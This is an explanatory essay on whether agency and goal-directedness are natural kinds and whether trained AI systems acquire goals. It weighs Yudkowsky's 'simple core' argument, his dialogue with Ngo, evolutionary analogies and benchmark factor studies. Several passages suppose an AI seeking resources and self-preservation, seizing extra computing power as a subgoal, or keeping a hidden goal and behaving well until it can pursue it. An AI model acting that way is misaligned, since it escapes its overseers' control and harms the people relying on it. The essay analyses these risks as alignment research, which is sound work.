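# Are agency and goal-directedness natural concepts, and should learning systems be expected to acquire them?

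## What do "natural kind", "agent" and "goal-directed" mean in this debate?

Agency is the capacity to act, and goal-directedness is the tendency to act so as to bring about some outcome. People use both notions to explain behaviour by its results, as when they say that a mouse turned left because the cheese was on the left. Developers train most learning systems either to predict something, such as the next word of a text, or to complete tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. They don't write desires into these systems, so a practical question in artificial intelligence research is whether to expect the systems to acquire desires through training anyway.

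Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In the online *Resources for Chapter 3* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to cause those AIs to want things. They use "want" to mean that the AI will reliably steer the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but doubts whether we should reason about AI as having agency and preferences in the first place.

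If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a company that set out only to build a very good predictor would, at some level of ability, get a system with its own goals unless it worked deliberately to prevent this. If they are wrong, only developers who set out to build goal-directed AI will get it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that some prominent researchers have called for explicitly non-agentic designs, which is useful advice only if capable systems can do without goals. The advice is motivated by worry about how systems will pursue goals in conditions their designers did not foresee. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that goal pursuit can become pathological in those conditions, and that almost any goal gives a system some reason to acquire resources and preserve itself. Many companies are building agents on purpose,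 so even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, the danger would remain, but as a result of developers' choices.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

This debate involves two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The representation claim is that a capable learner will form internal concepts of agents, goals and values. The structure claim is that a capable learner will itself come to pursue goals.

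To name the murderer before the last chapter, the ideal reader of a detective novel has to model what every suspect wants, knows and conceals. The reader can understand why the nephew needed the inheritance without wanting it or acting to get it. Similarly, a program that only predicts how such novels continue could have rich concepts of motive and no motives of its own. A heat-seeking missile is the reverse case. A sensor in its nose detects where the heat is coming from, and its fins turn to keep it closing on the source. It can pursue a target that swerves and changes speed, but nothing inside it represents pursuit, targets or goals in general.

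Some living things are cases like the missile. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the alignment researcher describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell tracks whether the sugar concentration around it is rising or falling. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If a sugar cube is dropped into a tray of these bacteria, they soon gather round it. Wentworth observes that biologists describe the cell as modelling its surroundings and making decisions, but their actual models of it are simple dynamical systems in which nothing is labelled "goal". Philosophers have run into the same difficulty. The standard theory of action explains what an agent does by its beliefs, desires and intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, that theory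 looks too demanding for simple organisms, some of which seem to act without mental representations.

So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other. If researchers found a concept of "goal" inside a language model, that would be evidence that the model represents goals, as the detective reader does, but not that it pursues one, as the missile does. The two claims may still be linked, since a system that already represents goals might need only a small change to adopt one, but someone has to show that link. In a list of dangers that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky argues for the structure claim by appealing to a "simple core", a short common explanation of why complicated cognitive machines work. He denies that alignment has such a core, so whether human values are natural in the way that agency might be is a separate question.

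### Natural kinds and natural abstractions

A natural kind is a category that reflects divisions in the world rather than only the interests of the people classifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the metal zinc as a clear example. "Culinary vegetables" is not a natural kind, because the category reflects cooks' purposes more than differences among plants. Khalidi explains in his 2023 book *Natural Kinds* that "natural" has several opposites, and that the relevant one here is "arbitrary" or "conventional" rather than "artificial". Machines could therefore belong to a natural kind, and the fact that engineers make them does not settle whether agents form one.

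A word can seem useful without picking out a natural kind. Jade, for example, is two distinct minerals that share a name. "Agent" could turn out to be similar. It covers bacteria, shoppers, firms and chatbots, which may have nothing in common except that humans find it convenient to describe them in the same vocabulary. Conventionalists go further and deny that any classification is privileged, including those of science. Khalidi illustrates their view with American and British butchers, who cut up the same animal differently. It would be odd for either group to claim that its cuts are the only correct ones. He replies on the realists' behalf that scientific categories support prediction and control too well for their success to be a fluke. Applied to agents, this reply can be tested empirically by checking whether the category lets people predict things about a newly discovered agent that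 they could not have worked out from the features that led them to call it one.

A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that many different learners would arrive at because the world makes it useful for prediction. For example, almost anyone predicting how a gas will behave does better with its temperature than with a list of molecular positions, whatever else they care about. The idea is close to that of a natural kind but easier to test, because one can train many learners and compare the concepts they form. However, agreement among learners does not by itself show that a category is objective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives two explanations for classifications that recur across cultures. The categories may be objective, or human minds may share a make-up that makes those groupings stand out. Similarly, two networks trained on human writing may agree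 about agents because agents are a real category in the world, or because both networks absorbed the way humans talk.

Abstractions in this sense concern the world, and Wentworth insists on separating them from a learner's internal organisation. He argues that saying a learner's internals will come to mirror the world's natural abstractions is a substantive claim only if the two are distinct.

### Agents, goals and the machinery behind them

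"Agent" has no settled meaning in computing. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test such systems, compares companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A product could meet both definitions whether it contained a goal or a very large stock of routines, so the commercial label is no evidence for the structure claim. Philosophical usage varies just as widely. In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change, but philosophers usually mean only a being capable of intentional action.

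The most useful sense for this debate lies between these extremes. It defines an agent as a system whose actions result from selection for their effects on the world. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because nothing selected it for stopping water. But this definition doesn't specify what does the selecting, and Kenton and colleagues show that this affects which systems count as agents. Under their stricter test, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching it as before, so it fails the test. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. By the same reasoning, the missile passes only if its engineers are counted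 as part of the system.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar verdict on systems that learn from rewards. After training, the policy is usually frozen and will not adjust if its actions start to have different effects, so it generally fails the test, while the training process as a whole counts as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The interesting form of the structure claim concerns trained systems that do some of the selecting themselves. A system that could detect a change and immediately revise its actions would pass the test without a designer's help.

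Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's tendency to bring about some outcome explains its behaviour. The word "agent" obscures these differences of degree because it suggests a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness using an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. They define a system as goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that assuming it is optimising for that outcome predicts its choices. For example, a mouse that always turns toward the cheese scores high, and one that turns at random scores zero.

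Researchers state such a hypothesis precisely using a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The mouse's might give 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. The scale is arbitrary, so 10 and 5 would express the same preference. A utility function can be an observer's summary of behaviour and need not exist inside the animal.

A world model is an internal representation from which a system can predict the consequences of actions. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps a type of situation to a response without comparing outcomes, such as braking at a red light. Having a world model does not by itself make a system an agent. *A Behavioural and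 Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network came to represent the state of the board and relied on that representation to predict legal moves, which does not require wanting to win.

### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. During training, the network processes some examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process, often millions of times. The loss depends only on outputs, so two networks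 that respond identically to every training example get the same score even if they work differently inside, just as infinitely many curves can pass through the same five points. Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their examples, so many settings of the weights do equally well in training but differ on inputs that training never covered.

Gradient descent and natural selection are both forms of outer optimisation, meaning processes that shape a system from outside. Yudkowsky argues that even intensive training on an exact loss function does not create an explicit representation of that function inside the AI that the AI then pursues. He also argues that developers have no general method for putting a chosen inner property into a system or verifying that it is there, because they can score only outward behaviour. His argument weakens confidence that a trained system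 will have the goal its makers intended, and it also leaves open the possibility that the system has no goal.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The network's design, its starting weights and the size of the training steps all contribute to it. One possibility is that learning methods prefer solutions with a short description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. For example, "alternate one and zero a million times" is a short description of a long string, while a record of a million coin tosses almost never has a description much shorter than the record itself.

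### The parcel robot

An example makes these distinctions easier to follow. Suppose a robot carries parcels between rooms connected by doors. Each parcel has a label naming the room where it belongs. The robot can tell which room it is in, read the label and choose a door. Training rewards it when a parcel reaches the room on its label.

That training could produce a robot with a stored goal, a planner and a map that serves as its world model. The goal is that the parcel be in the room on its label. The planner tries out routes on the map, compares where they lead and picks the door that starts the shortest successful one. Alignment researchers call a trained system of this sort an inner optimiser because it searches for actions or plans that score well on some objective. The training could instead produce a table of habits, with one row for each pairing of the robot's current room and the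 room on the label. Each row specifies a door, and the robot looks up the row and goes through that door. No row includes an outcome, and the robot compares nothing. Lassiter and Bent's survey uses older terms for these designs: deliberative architecture for the first, reactive architecture for the second and hybrid for combinations of the two.

On ordinary days the two robots can make exactly the same moves. If someone locks a door, the planning robot goes through another room once its map shows the change. The robot with the table drives up to the locked door and stays there, unless training gave it rows for locked doors. If all parcels must go to the mail room instead, the planner needs only one change to its stored goal, while the table needs new entries throughout.

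Even such tests can mislead. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why behaviour alone does not settle what goal a system is pursuing. First, a system may fail because it lacks an ability, not because it lacks the goal. A planning robot with a faulty map will also get stuck at the locked door. Second, a system with a different goal may behave well for as long as that serves its goal. A planning robot whose stored goal is an empty tray will deliver parcels until it finds another way to empty the tray, such as tipping them out of a window.

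The representation claim also applies to the robot if there are people in the building. To avoid collisions, the robot may learn that a clerk holding an empty cup is on her way to the kitchen. It would then represent someone else's goal, even though it still uses the table to choose every door.

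## What is the argument from a simple core, and where could it fail?

Yudkowsky expects training to produce something more like the planning robot than the robot with a table, but far more capable. He gives his reasons in items 21 and 22 of *AGI Ruin*, the June 2022 list of dangers that MIRI publishes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system whose abilities are at least as broad as a person's.

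Item 21 is about which mistakes training corrects. Yudkowsky holds that three questions have "a single bucket of answers": what the environment is really like, how to figure it out, and which possible outputs would cause the world to have certain properties. He thinks even a simple training process pushes systems into that bucket. A false belief or a faulty way of updating beliefs leads to wrong predictions, and gradient descent can fix the faulty updating. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". In his view, nothing similar happens with utility functions, because many different ones are internally consistent, and training doesn't select a good one over a bad one that produces the same behaviour on the training cases. He concludes that capabilities "generalize further than alignment", meaning that a system's skills will carry over to unfamiliar situations better than the goals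 its makers intended.

In item 22, Yudkowsky proposes an explanation for why skills carry over at all. He claims that there is a "relatively simple core structure that explains why complicated cognitive machines work", and that this is why general intelligence exists and not just a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions. He says the structure suits any environment with enough regularity to exploit, which is how humans came to walk on the Moon. He adds that alignment has no such core.

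Put together, the part about capabilities runs as follows:

1. General intelligence exists. People can design spacecraft although nothing in their ancestors' lives selected for it, so human ability isn't a heap of special-purpose tricks.
2. One short explanation accounts for this generality.
3. The structure that it describes works in any orderly environment, including ones a system has never met.
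4. Outer optimisation finds this structure, because training penalises wrong predictions and the faulty methods behind them.
5. So the capabilities of a system that acquires the structure will carry over far beyond its training.

None of these steps mentions a goal. In item 22, a goal comes in only through Yudkowsky's wording, when he describes training that continues until the system has become "a powerful inner optimizer". Getting from the five steps to the structure claim requires showing that the core includes a goal the system keeps pursuing, or at least tends to come with one.

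### An explanation or a mechanism?

One difficulty is that a short explanation can cover machines that have no part in common. The laws of thermodynamics limit both steam and diesel engines, but no engine has a component that is the second law. If the simple core is like that, it is a fact about what every successful cognitive system must accomplish, and systems with very different insides could accomplish it. If the core is instead a piece of machinery, such as a general-purpose search procedure, training could build it once and reuse it everywhere. Yudkowsky seems to need the second reading in item 22, where he writes of outer optimisation infusing capabilities into a system. Human generality is decent evidence for the first reading but weaker evidence for the second, because a large collection of overlapping skills, pooled through language and writing, might also get people to the Moon.

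The step about prediction errors also has a gap, because training corrects false beliefs only about things that it tests. A network that is right on every training example and wrong about everything else is not penalised, and Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about utility functions. He responds that a repaired method of prediction fits in easily with the rest of a system's predictive machinery, so a repair prompted by one error tends to help elsewhere. This is plausible for methods such as counting or tracking objects, but less convincing for the thousands of local facts that a capable system also needs.

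The question about outputs in item 21 also differs from the other two. A network trained only to predict text takes no actions in the world during training, so nothing penalises it for choosing actions badly. Item 21 gives a reason to expect such a network to acquire a good world model and good methods of inference. It gives no direct reason to expect skill at choosing actions that bring about particular outcomes, except insofar as predicting what people write requires modelling how people choose such actions. The argument applies more strongly to systems trained on tasks, because their training does correct bad choices.

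### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky had defended the same idea at greater length in September 2021, in a chat with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Soares moderated and MIRI later published. They argued about whether the ability to understand the world can be separated from the ability to act on it. Ngo opened by suggesting that systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Developers might then build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic.

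Yudkowsky replied by contrasting shallow and deep patterns of problem-solving. A shallow pattern is a memorised response that works for cases close to those in training, while a deep pattern works across many problems because it captures what they have in common. His stock example is that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but incapable of driving blue ones. A builder could try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them, because the two tasks are nearly the same.

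Ngo's test case was a theorem-proving program, which he thought could far surpass humans without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematicians reuse reasoning that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. He noted that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He thinks that in all these tasks, the solver searches for an input that some function maps to a high-scoring result. A mathematician considers a possible lemma, works out what would follow from it, and judges whether that helps prove the theorem. An engineer or a general considers an action, works out its consequences and judges those. On Yudkowsky's view, the function changes from task to task, but much of the rest stays the same.

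He then conceded that his model of intelligence did not rule out a program that proves a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge stock of shallow patterns and searching very widely. He even thought it plausibly much easier to build a non-agentic superhuman theorem-prover than an agentic one. He was more worried about science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to devise experiments to distinguish between them, which is already planning. So in the dialogue the claim is one of degree, and how close a system comes to general steering depends on what its developers train it to do.

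Yudkowsky expects training to find deep patterns, even though shallow ones also reduce the loss, because hard problems contain many subproblems. A set of overlapping patterns can solve all of them, and he expects most ways of searching to find such a set before they find a separate solution for each. He also argued that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A book listing the right response to every observation would be unmanageably long, while a goal together with a model and a search procedure can be much shorter.

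The parcel robot shows how fast the difference grows. In a building with ten rooms, the table needs a hundred rows, one for each pairing of current room and destination. If the building also has twenty doors, any of which may be locked, there are about a million combinations of locked and open doors, so the table would need about a hundred million rows to cover every case. The planner needs only its map and a note of which doors are locked.

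But a designer would rarely have to choose between a complete table and a planner. A rule such as "if the door is locked, try the next nearest one" handles most cases with almost no memory or computation. Search also takes time to run, which the comparison of lengths ignores. Perfect planning is infeasible in most real settings, so any system that works must take shortcuts, and a system made largely of shortcuts may not divide neatly into a goal and the means of pursuing it. The rule-book argument is therefore a strong argument against pure tables, but a much weaker one against the many designs between tables and planners.

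### How much depends on not knowing the mechanism?

Yudkowsky said several times in the dialogue that he could not convey what the deep patterns are, and that a listener might need homework exercises to see them. He argued instead that people who don't know what proving theorems and steering the world have in common will predictably imagine them as more separable than they are. Ngo replied that people also have the opposite bias, and tend to lump abilities together when they don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the brain areas that serve them, and who would be too quick to assume that any mind must both see and hear. If both biases are real, not knowing the mechanisms behind two abilities is no reason to assume either that they are separable or that they go together.

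Ngo's own examples were long-term memory and self-awareness. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours might reason very well within that span but fail to keep track of what it was doing over a month, because training never rewarded it for doing so. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or fragments of words) and could then handle about 4,000. This is a fair warning against relying on limits that training happened to impose. But it concerns how much text a model can use, and a model with a longer memory does not necessarily have lasting goals.

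They also disagreed about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Ngo counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since it could do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky attributed its performance to a vast number of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers to such models would not by itself lead to AGI. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later written summary, rejects this division. Ngo sees a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argues that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others, and that when the patterns come from the real world, it gradually develops a world model. He admits that his view deserves less credit for being post hoc, since he was closer to Yudkowsky's position before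 the GPT models appeared.

If Ngo is right, a system can get much closer to general intelligence by improving at prediction, without needing to suddenly acquire a simple core. Yudkowsky's view is harder to assess, since anyone can call a capable but goalless system "shallow" after the fact. But both men accepted in the dialogue that a shallow system should fail on problems mildly outside its training data, which provides a way to test for shallowness. If a system passed such tests across many fields and still showed no sign of pursuing goals, that would be evidence against the link between depth and agency.

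### The work and the engines

On the second day, Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't output plans without pursuing any outcome, just as the visual cortex recognises objects without pursuing one. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". A plan is a path through time to an outcome, and in his view the consequentialism lies in the work of finding such paths, regardless of what finds them. He asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but its outputs would be at least as dangerous as those of a superintelligence that wanted paperclips.

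Yudkowsky's example of a cat complicates the picture. A cat catches mice under many different conditions, so the cat as a whole searches, in Yudkowsky's sense, for movements that end with a caught mouse. But he doubted that anyone could point to the part of the brain where this search happens. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and later the cat looks up the adjusted patterns. These all point toward catching mice because past failures shaped them. On this account, a cat is largely a very good table of habits. Yudkowsky added that humans do more explicit searching, which he thought partly explains why they, unlike cats, have spaceships.

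One reader of the published dialogue proposed two separate terms. An outcome pump is a system that reliably brings about a narrow range of outcomes from a wide range of starting points, as judged by an outside observer. A consequentialist, in the reader's stricter sense, is a system that does the predicting and comparing itself, or that owes its behaviour to something in its past that did. Any competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. The converse, that only a consequentialist can be an outcome pump, is contested, and as stated it is false, because a fire reliably turns many kinds of forest into ash without calculating anything. A defender can exclude fires by restricting the claim to pumps that someone could redirect to a different outcome, but the argument then depends heavily on that restriction.

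Yudkowsky responded by setting the second term aside. He advised thinking first about powerful outcome pumps and only later about how they operate, so that one understands the work before the engines. The reader wondered whether physics had developed in the opposite order, with people arriving at the concept of work by thinking hard about particular engines.

The advice makes sense for someone worried about danger, because a plan that would kill people is dangerous whether a mind, a table or a time machine produced it. But it doesn't help the structure claim, which is about the engine. A description of the work can establish that claim only if just one kind of engine can do the work. The simple-core argument therefore leaves open whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture, a question associated with the researcher Scott Garrabrant.

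### Does the core include a lasting goal?

A satellite navigation device has a map, a search procedure and a way of scoring routes. It finds the best route to whatever address the driver enters, but it has no goal of reaching any destination after the driver switches it off. So a system can predict, search and even apply a goal while answering a question, without carrying any goal from one question to the next.

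Ngo put nearly this case to Yudkowsky. He described a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan, and whose users give it only imaginary situations. He suggested that this differs from an agent trying to achieve something in the situation it is really in. Yudkowsky granted that such a system is coherent and would be somewhat less dangerous, but he doubted that gradient descent would produce it, even with a loss function designed for the purpose. He added that if its users gave it the actual world as the situation, it would become the dangerous planner without any internal change. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger lay in "the structure of planning" and that Ngo was wrong to locate it in caring about reality.

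This argument shows that a strong general planner needs little change to become an agent, and that a user could make that change carelessly or on purpose. That is a serious worry, but it does not show that the planner already has a goal of its own.

The other texts do less to close the gap. In item 21 Yudkowsky assumes that the system has a utility function and argues that training does not determine which one. Item 22 contains the phrase about an inner optimiser but gives no argument for it. In the dialogue he also says that anyone who does better than lying on the ground and twitching at random is steering toward something they prefer. That is true if "prefer" describes only outward behaviour, but in that sense a thermostat has preferences too. The online resources for his and Soares's 2025 book assert the further step outright, but they use "want" to describe only how reliably a system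 steers, so that claim too is mostly about the work.

Long projects provide a better argument that an AI would have a lasting goal. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a machine that nobody knows how to build. The AI will have to decide what to read, notice that it needs to learn more chemistry, learn it, and return to the original problem. Over weeks of this, something has to keep the purpose fixed while the immediate tasks change. The same habit of setting subgoals might lead the AI to conclude that more computing power would help, and to acquire some. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a powerful system would pursue only harmless subgoals, such as reading an article. The argument makes it plausible that capable systems will hold goals for as long as a project lasts. It doesn't show that the goal will outlast the project or differ from the one the user supplied.

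The argument from a simple core also doesn't specify how difficult a task must be before the argument applies. A chess program searches and scores moves very well without having acquired goals beyond the board. If the argument fails for chess but holds for taking over the galaxy, there must be a reason why it starts to hold at some level of difficulty in between, and curing cancer could lie on either side of that level. When Ngo asked why training should favour general superintelligences over other systems that score well, Yudkowsky said that it depends on how hard one optimises. He may be right that harder optimisation favours them, but his answer leaves open how much optimisation the systems people want to build would involve.

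### Human evolution as evidence

The main piece of evidence in MIRI's list is human history. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. This produced a generally intelligent species that mostly does not think about genetic fitness and invented contraception. In item 15, Yudkowsky stresses that humans diverged from genetic fitness late. On his account, farming began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion, and the divergence came only after that, when technology advanced in a burst that was very fast compared with natural selection. He infers that a system can look aligned with the process that shaped it for most of its rise and then diverge from it.

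He calls this "our one data point" for an outer process producing an inner general intelligence, and critics object that a single case is weak evidence. They add that natural selection is a different kind of optimiser from gradient descent. Natural selection changes genes, which specify a brain only loosely, and the brain then has to learn most of what it knows, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that do the computing. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and complained that people who make it give great weight to cases in which no general intelligence emerged, and little to the only case in which one did.

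Yudkowsky's complaint does not address a weakness in the evidence from humans that came up in his exchange with Ngo. Ngo argued that humans are more agentic because their genes pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to work out the world afresh, and because our ancestors spent their days surviving rather than solving mathematics problems. Yudkowsky agreed with the first point and did not object to the second. If Ngo is right, humans, the only known case, had special features that pushed them toward agency, and a network trained on text or proofs lacks at least some of those features. Ngo also suggested that humans want power over the world mainly because our ancestors competed for power within their tribes. Yudkowsky denied that this was the only reason, and thought that sufficiently capable minds would arrive at the same strategies by reasoning.

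Some critics instead compare training to the learning that happens within one human lifetime, with the brain's reward signals in place of the loss function. Here too, the reward signal doesn't simply become the person's goal, since people come to care about their friends and their work and seldom set out to maximise the signal itself. Both comparisons support Yudkowsky's warning that a trained system may not have the goal its developers trained it for, but they aren't much evidence that a system without evolved drives would have goals at all.

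### Does skill carry further than intended goals?

Critics of item 21 also question its asymmetry. Developers train models on human preferences as well as on facts, so alignment seems to "hit back" too. Critics can also point out that language models needed billions of words to become fluent, but then only thousands of examples of human feedback to start following instructions. The usual answer is that the loss function does the hitting back, and it never captures exactly what the developers want. Nearly any difficult, long-term task rewards competence, but very few reward signals favour precisely the intended goal. Some critics respond that a reward signal only has to reinforce good habits of thought. It needn't be safe to maximise, because the system may never treat it as a target.

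Another dispute is about how suddenly capabilities would improve. In the scenario alignment researchers call the "sharp left turn", capabilities suddenly start to generalise across many fields, and alignment methods that had worked until then fail together. A shared core would make this easier to imagine, since improving it would improve performance in every field at once. But the core could still improve gradually. AI companies push hard on every profitable field, which may use up easy gains early and keep progress smooth, leaving time to test safety methods on slightly weaker systems.

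A system might also have the capabilities without the goals. A chip-design program can be valuable without representing anything outside chip design. Humans are a mixed example, since they are very capable and care about many things but don't pursue any single objective to the limit. Proponents can accept both cases by saying that a narrow tool lacks the core and that humans have only fragments of it. The first reply limits the claim to general systems, and the second makes it harder to say how much of the core a system needs before the conclusion applies.

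*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how eight members of the team rated each item on Yudkowsky's list in 2022. Items 21 and 22 were among the sixteen on which they disagreed most, but item 8, in which Yudkowsky says that the best methods for solving wanted problems will also solve unwanted ones, was among those that drew the most agreement. This suggests that they found it easier to accept that skills spread to other problems than to accept the further claims Yudkowsky bases on that idea.

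The split over item 22 is hard to interpret because its summary combined two claims, that intelligence has a simple core and that alignment doesn't. The comments under the item concern only alignment. One person suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core, and another that some systems might be drawn toward alignment. So we can't tell from the poll how many of the eight respondents doubted that intelligence has a simple core. The respondents also noted that they often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied, and the form had only one rating for both.

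The remarks on neighbouring items are more informative. One respondent thought the sharp left turn unlikely. Another accepted that pure consequentialism conflicts with corrigibility, but rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's view that everything tends toward pure consequentialism. A third thought that natural abstractions probably exist, and so disagreed with item 33, in which Yudkowsky says that an AI's thoughts will not be built from the concepts people use. As item 33 shows, Yudkowsky's simple core is a claim about how minds work, and he does not infer from it that an AI would share human concepts such as "agent" or "goal". One of the questions that the team listed as underlying its disagreements was whether consequentialism is "a powerful attractor", which is close to asking whether the missing step in the argument is true.

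## Do the abilities of trained systems show a common core?

The simple-core argument begins from the premise that one short explanation accounts for general intelligence. If this holds for AI models, a model that does well at one kind of problem should usually do well at others, and training on one kind should improve performance on the rest. If training instead builds up many separate skills, it should help mainly with problems like those in the training data. Models should then have uneven abilities, and could fail at one skill while doing well at closely related ones.

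Researchers have already run hundreds of models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, so it is easy to check whether models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others.

### One dimension behind many scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people in 1904. Those who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, and he proposed a single hidden variable, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the psychologists' approach to AI models.

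The analysis starts with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, rescaled so that every column has the same spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance measures how well a single number per model can summarize the table. If all *k* benchmarks have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. With five benchmarks, the share is 20% if they are uncorrelated and 77% if every correlation is 0.71. Factor analysis is a related method that separates the variance the benchmarks have in common from the noise specific to each.

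Several teams have found one dominant dimension in this way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 language models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three together explained about 97%. In Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a general factor explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The first component in human test batteries, by comparison, typically explains 40–60%.

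Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on different benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test typically predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch relies on this agreement to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index.

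The exact shares deserve less weight than the overall pattern, because they depend on which models and tests are included. When Epoch analysed the scores behind an earlier version of its index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half the variance. The number of factors also varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores, while Ilić found one.

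### Why a common factor need not be a common mechanism

Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI models' abilities can correlate for a similar reason. Later models have usually had more computing power and data, so they do better on nearly everything. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its correlations.

Krakauer tried to remove this effect. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, his first component explained 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, so the passage of time explains some of the common factor but far from all of it.

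Release date is only a rough stand-in for scale, however, since companies release large and small models in the same month. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, built the same way at different sizes, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size accounted for just under half of the variation in that factor. When he fitted a statistical model that includes size as a separate term and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, the factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

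Kearns concludes that the single factor was illusory, but one of his comparisons weakens that conclusion. The S-shaped model produces almost the same split without the size term (41%, 37% and 14%). The factor therefore seems to have broken up because the curve changed, and accounting for size added little. Size clearly matters to these scores, but his analysis does not show that a general factor is just size.

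Krakauer also thinks the common factor is weakening as companies specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from the year after March 2023 to 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. But the later group contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the share could not fall below a third even if the scores were unrelated. When he instead adds models to a single growing table, the share stays above 90%. He also reports that once he subtracts the common factor, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of that. The common factor is nearly the average of the five benchmarks, so subtracting it forces the remainders to cancel out, which gives an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

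Even a strong common factor that survived every correction would not show that models share a mechanism. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, argued in 1916 that tests will correlate if each draws on a different sample from a large stock of small abilities. Suppose there are a thousand small skills, and each benchmark depends on a random hundred of them. A model with 600 of the skills will beat a model with 300 on nearly every benchmark, and one component will dominate the analysis, even though no single skill matters for every benchmark. Language models also learn from much the same internet text, so they may acquire similar skills in a similar order.

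Epoch distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In the deep world, developers can only raise a single underlying ability, and when they do, their model gets better at everything. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because their customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

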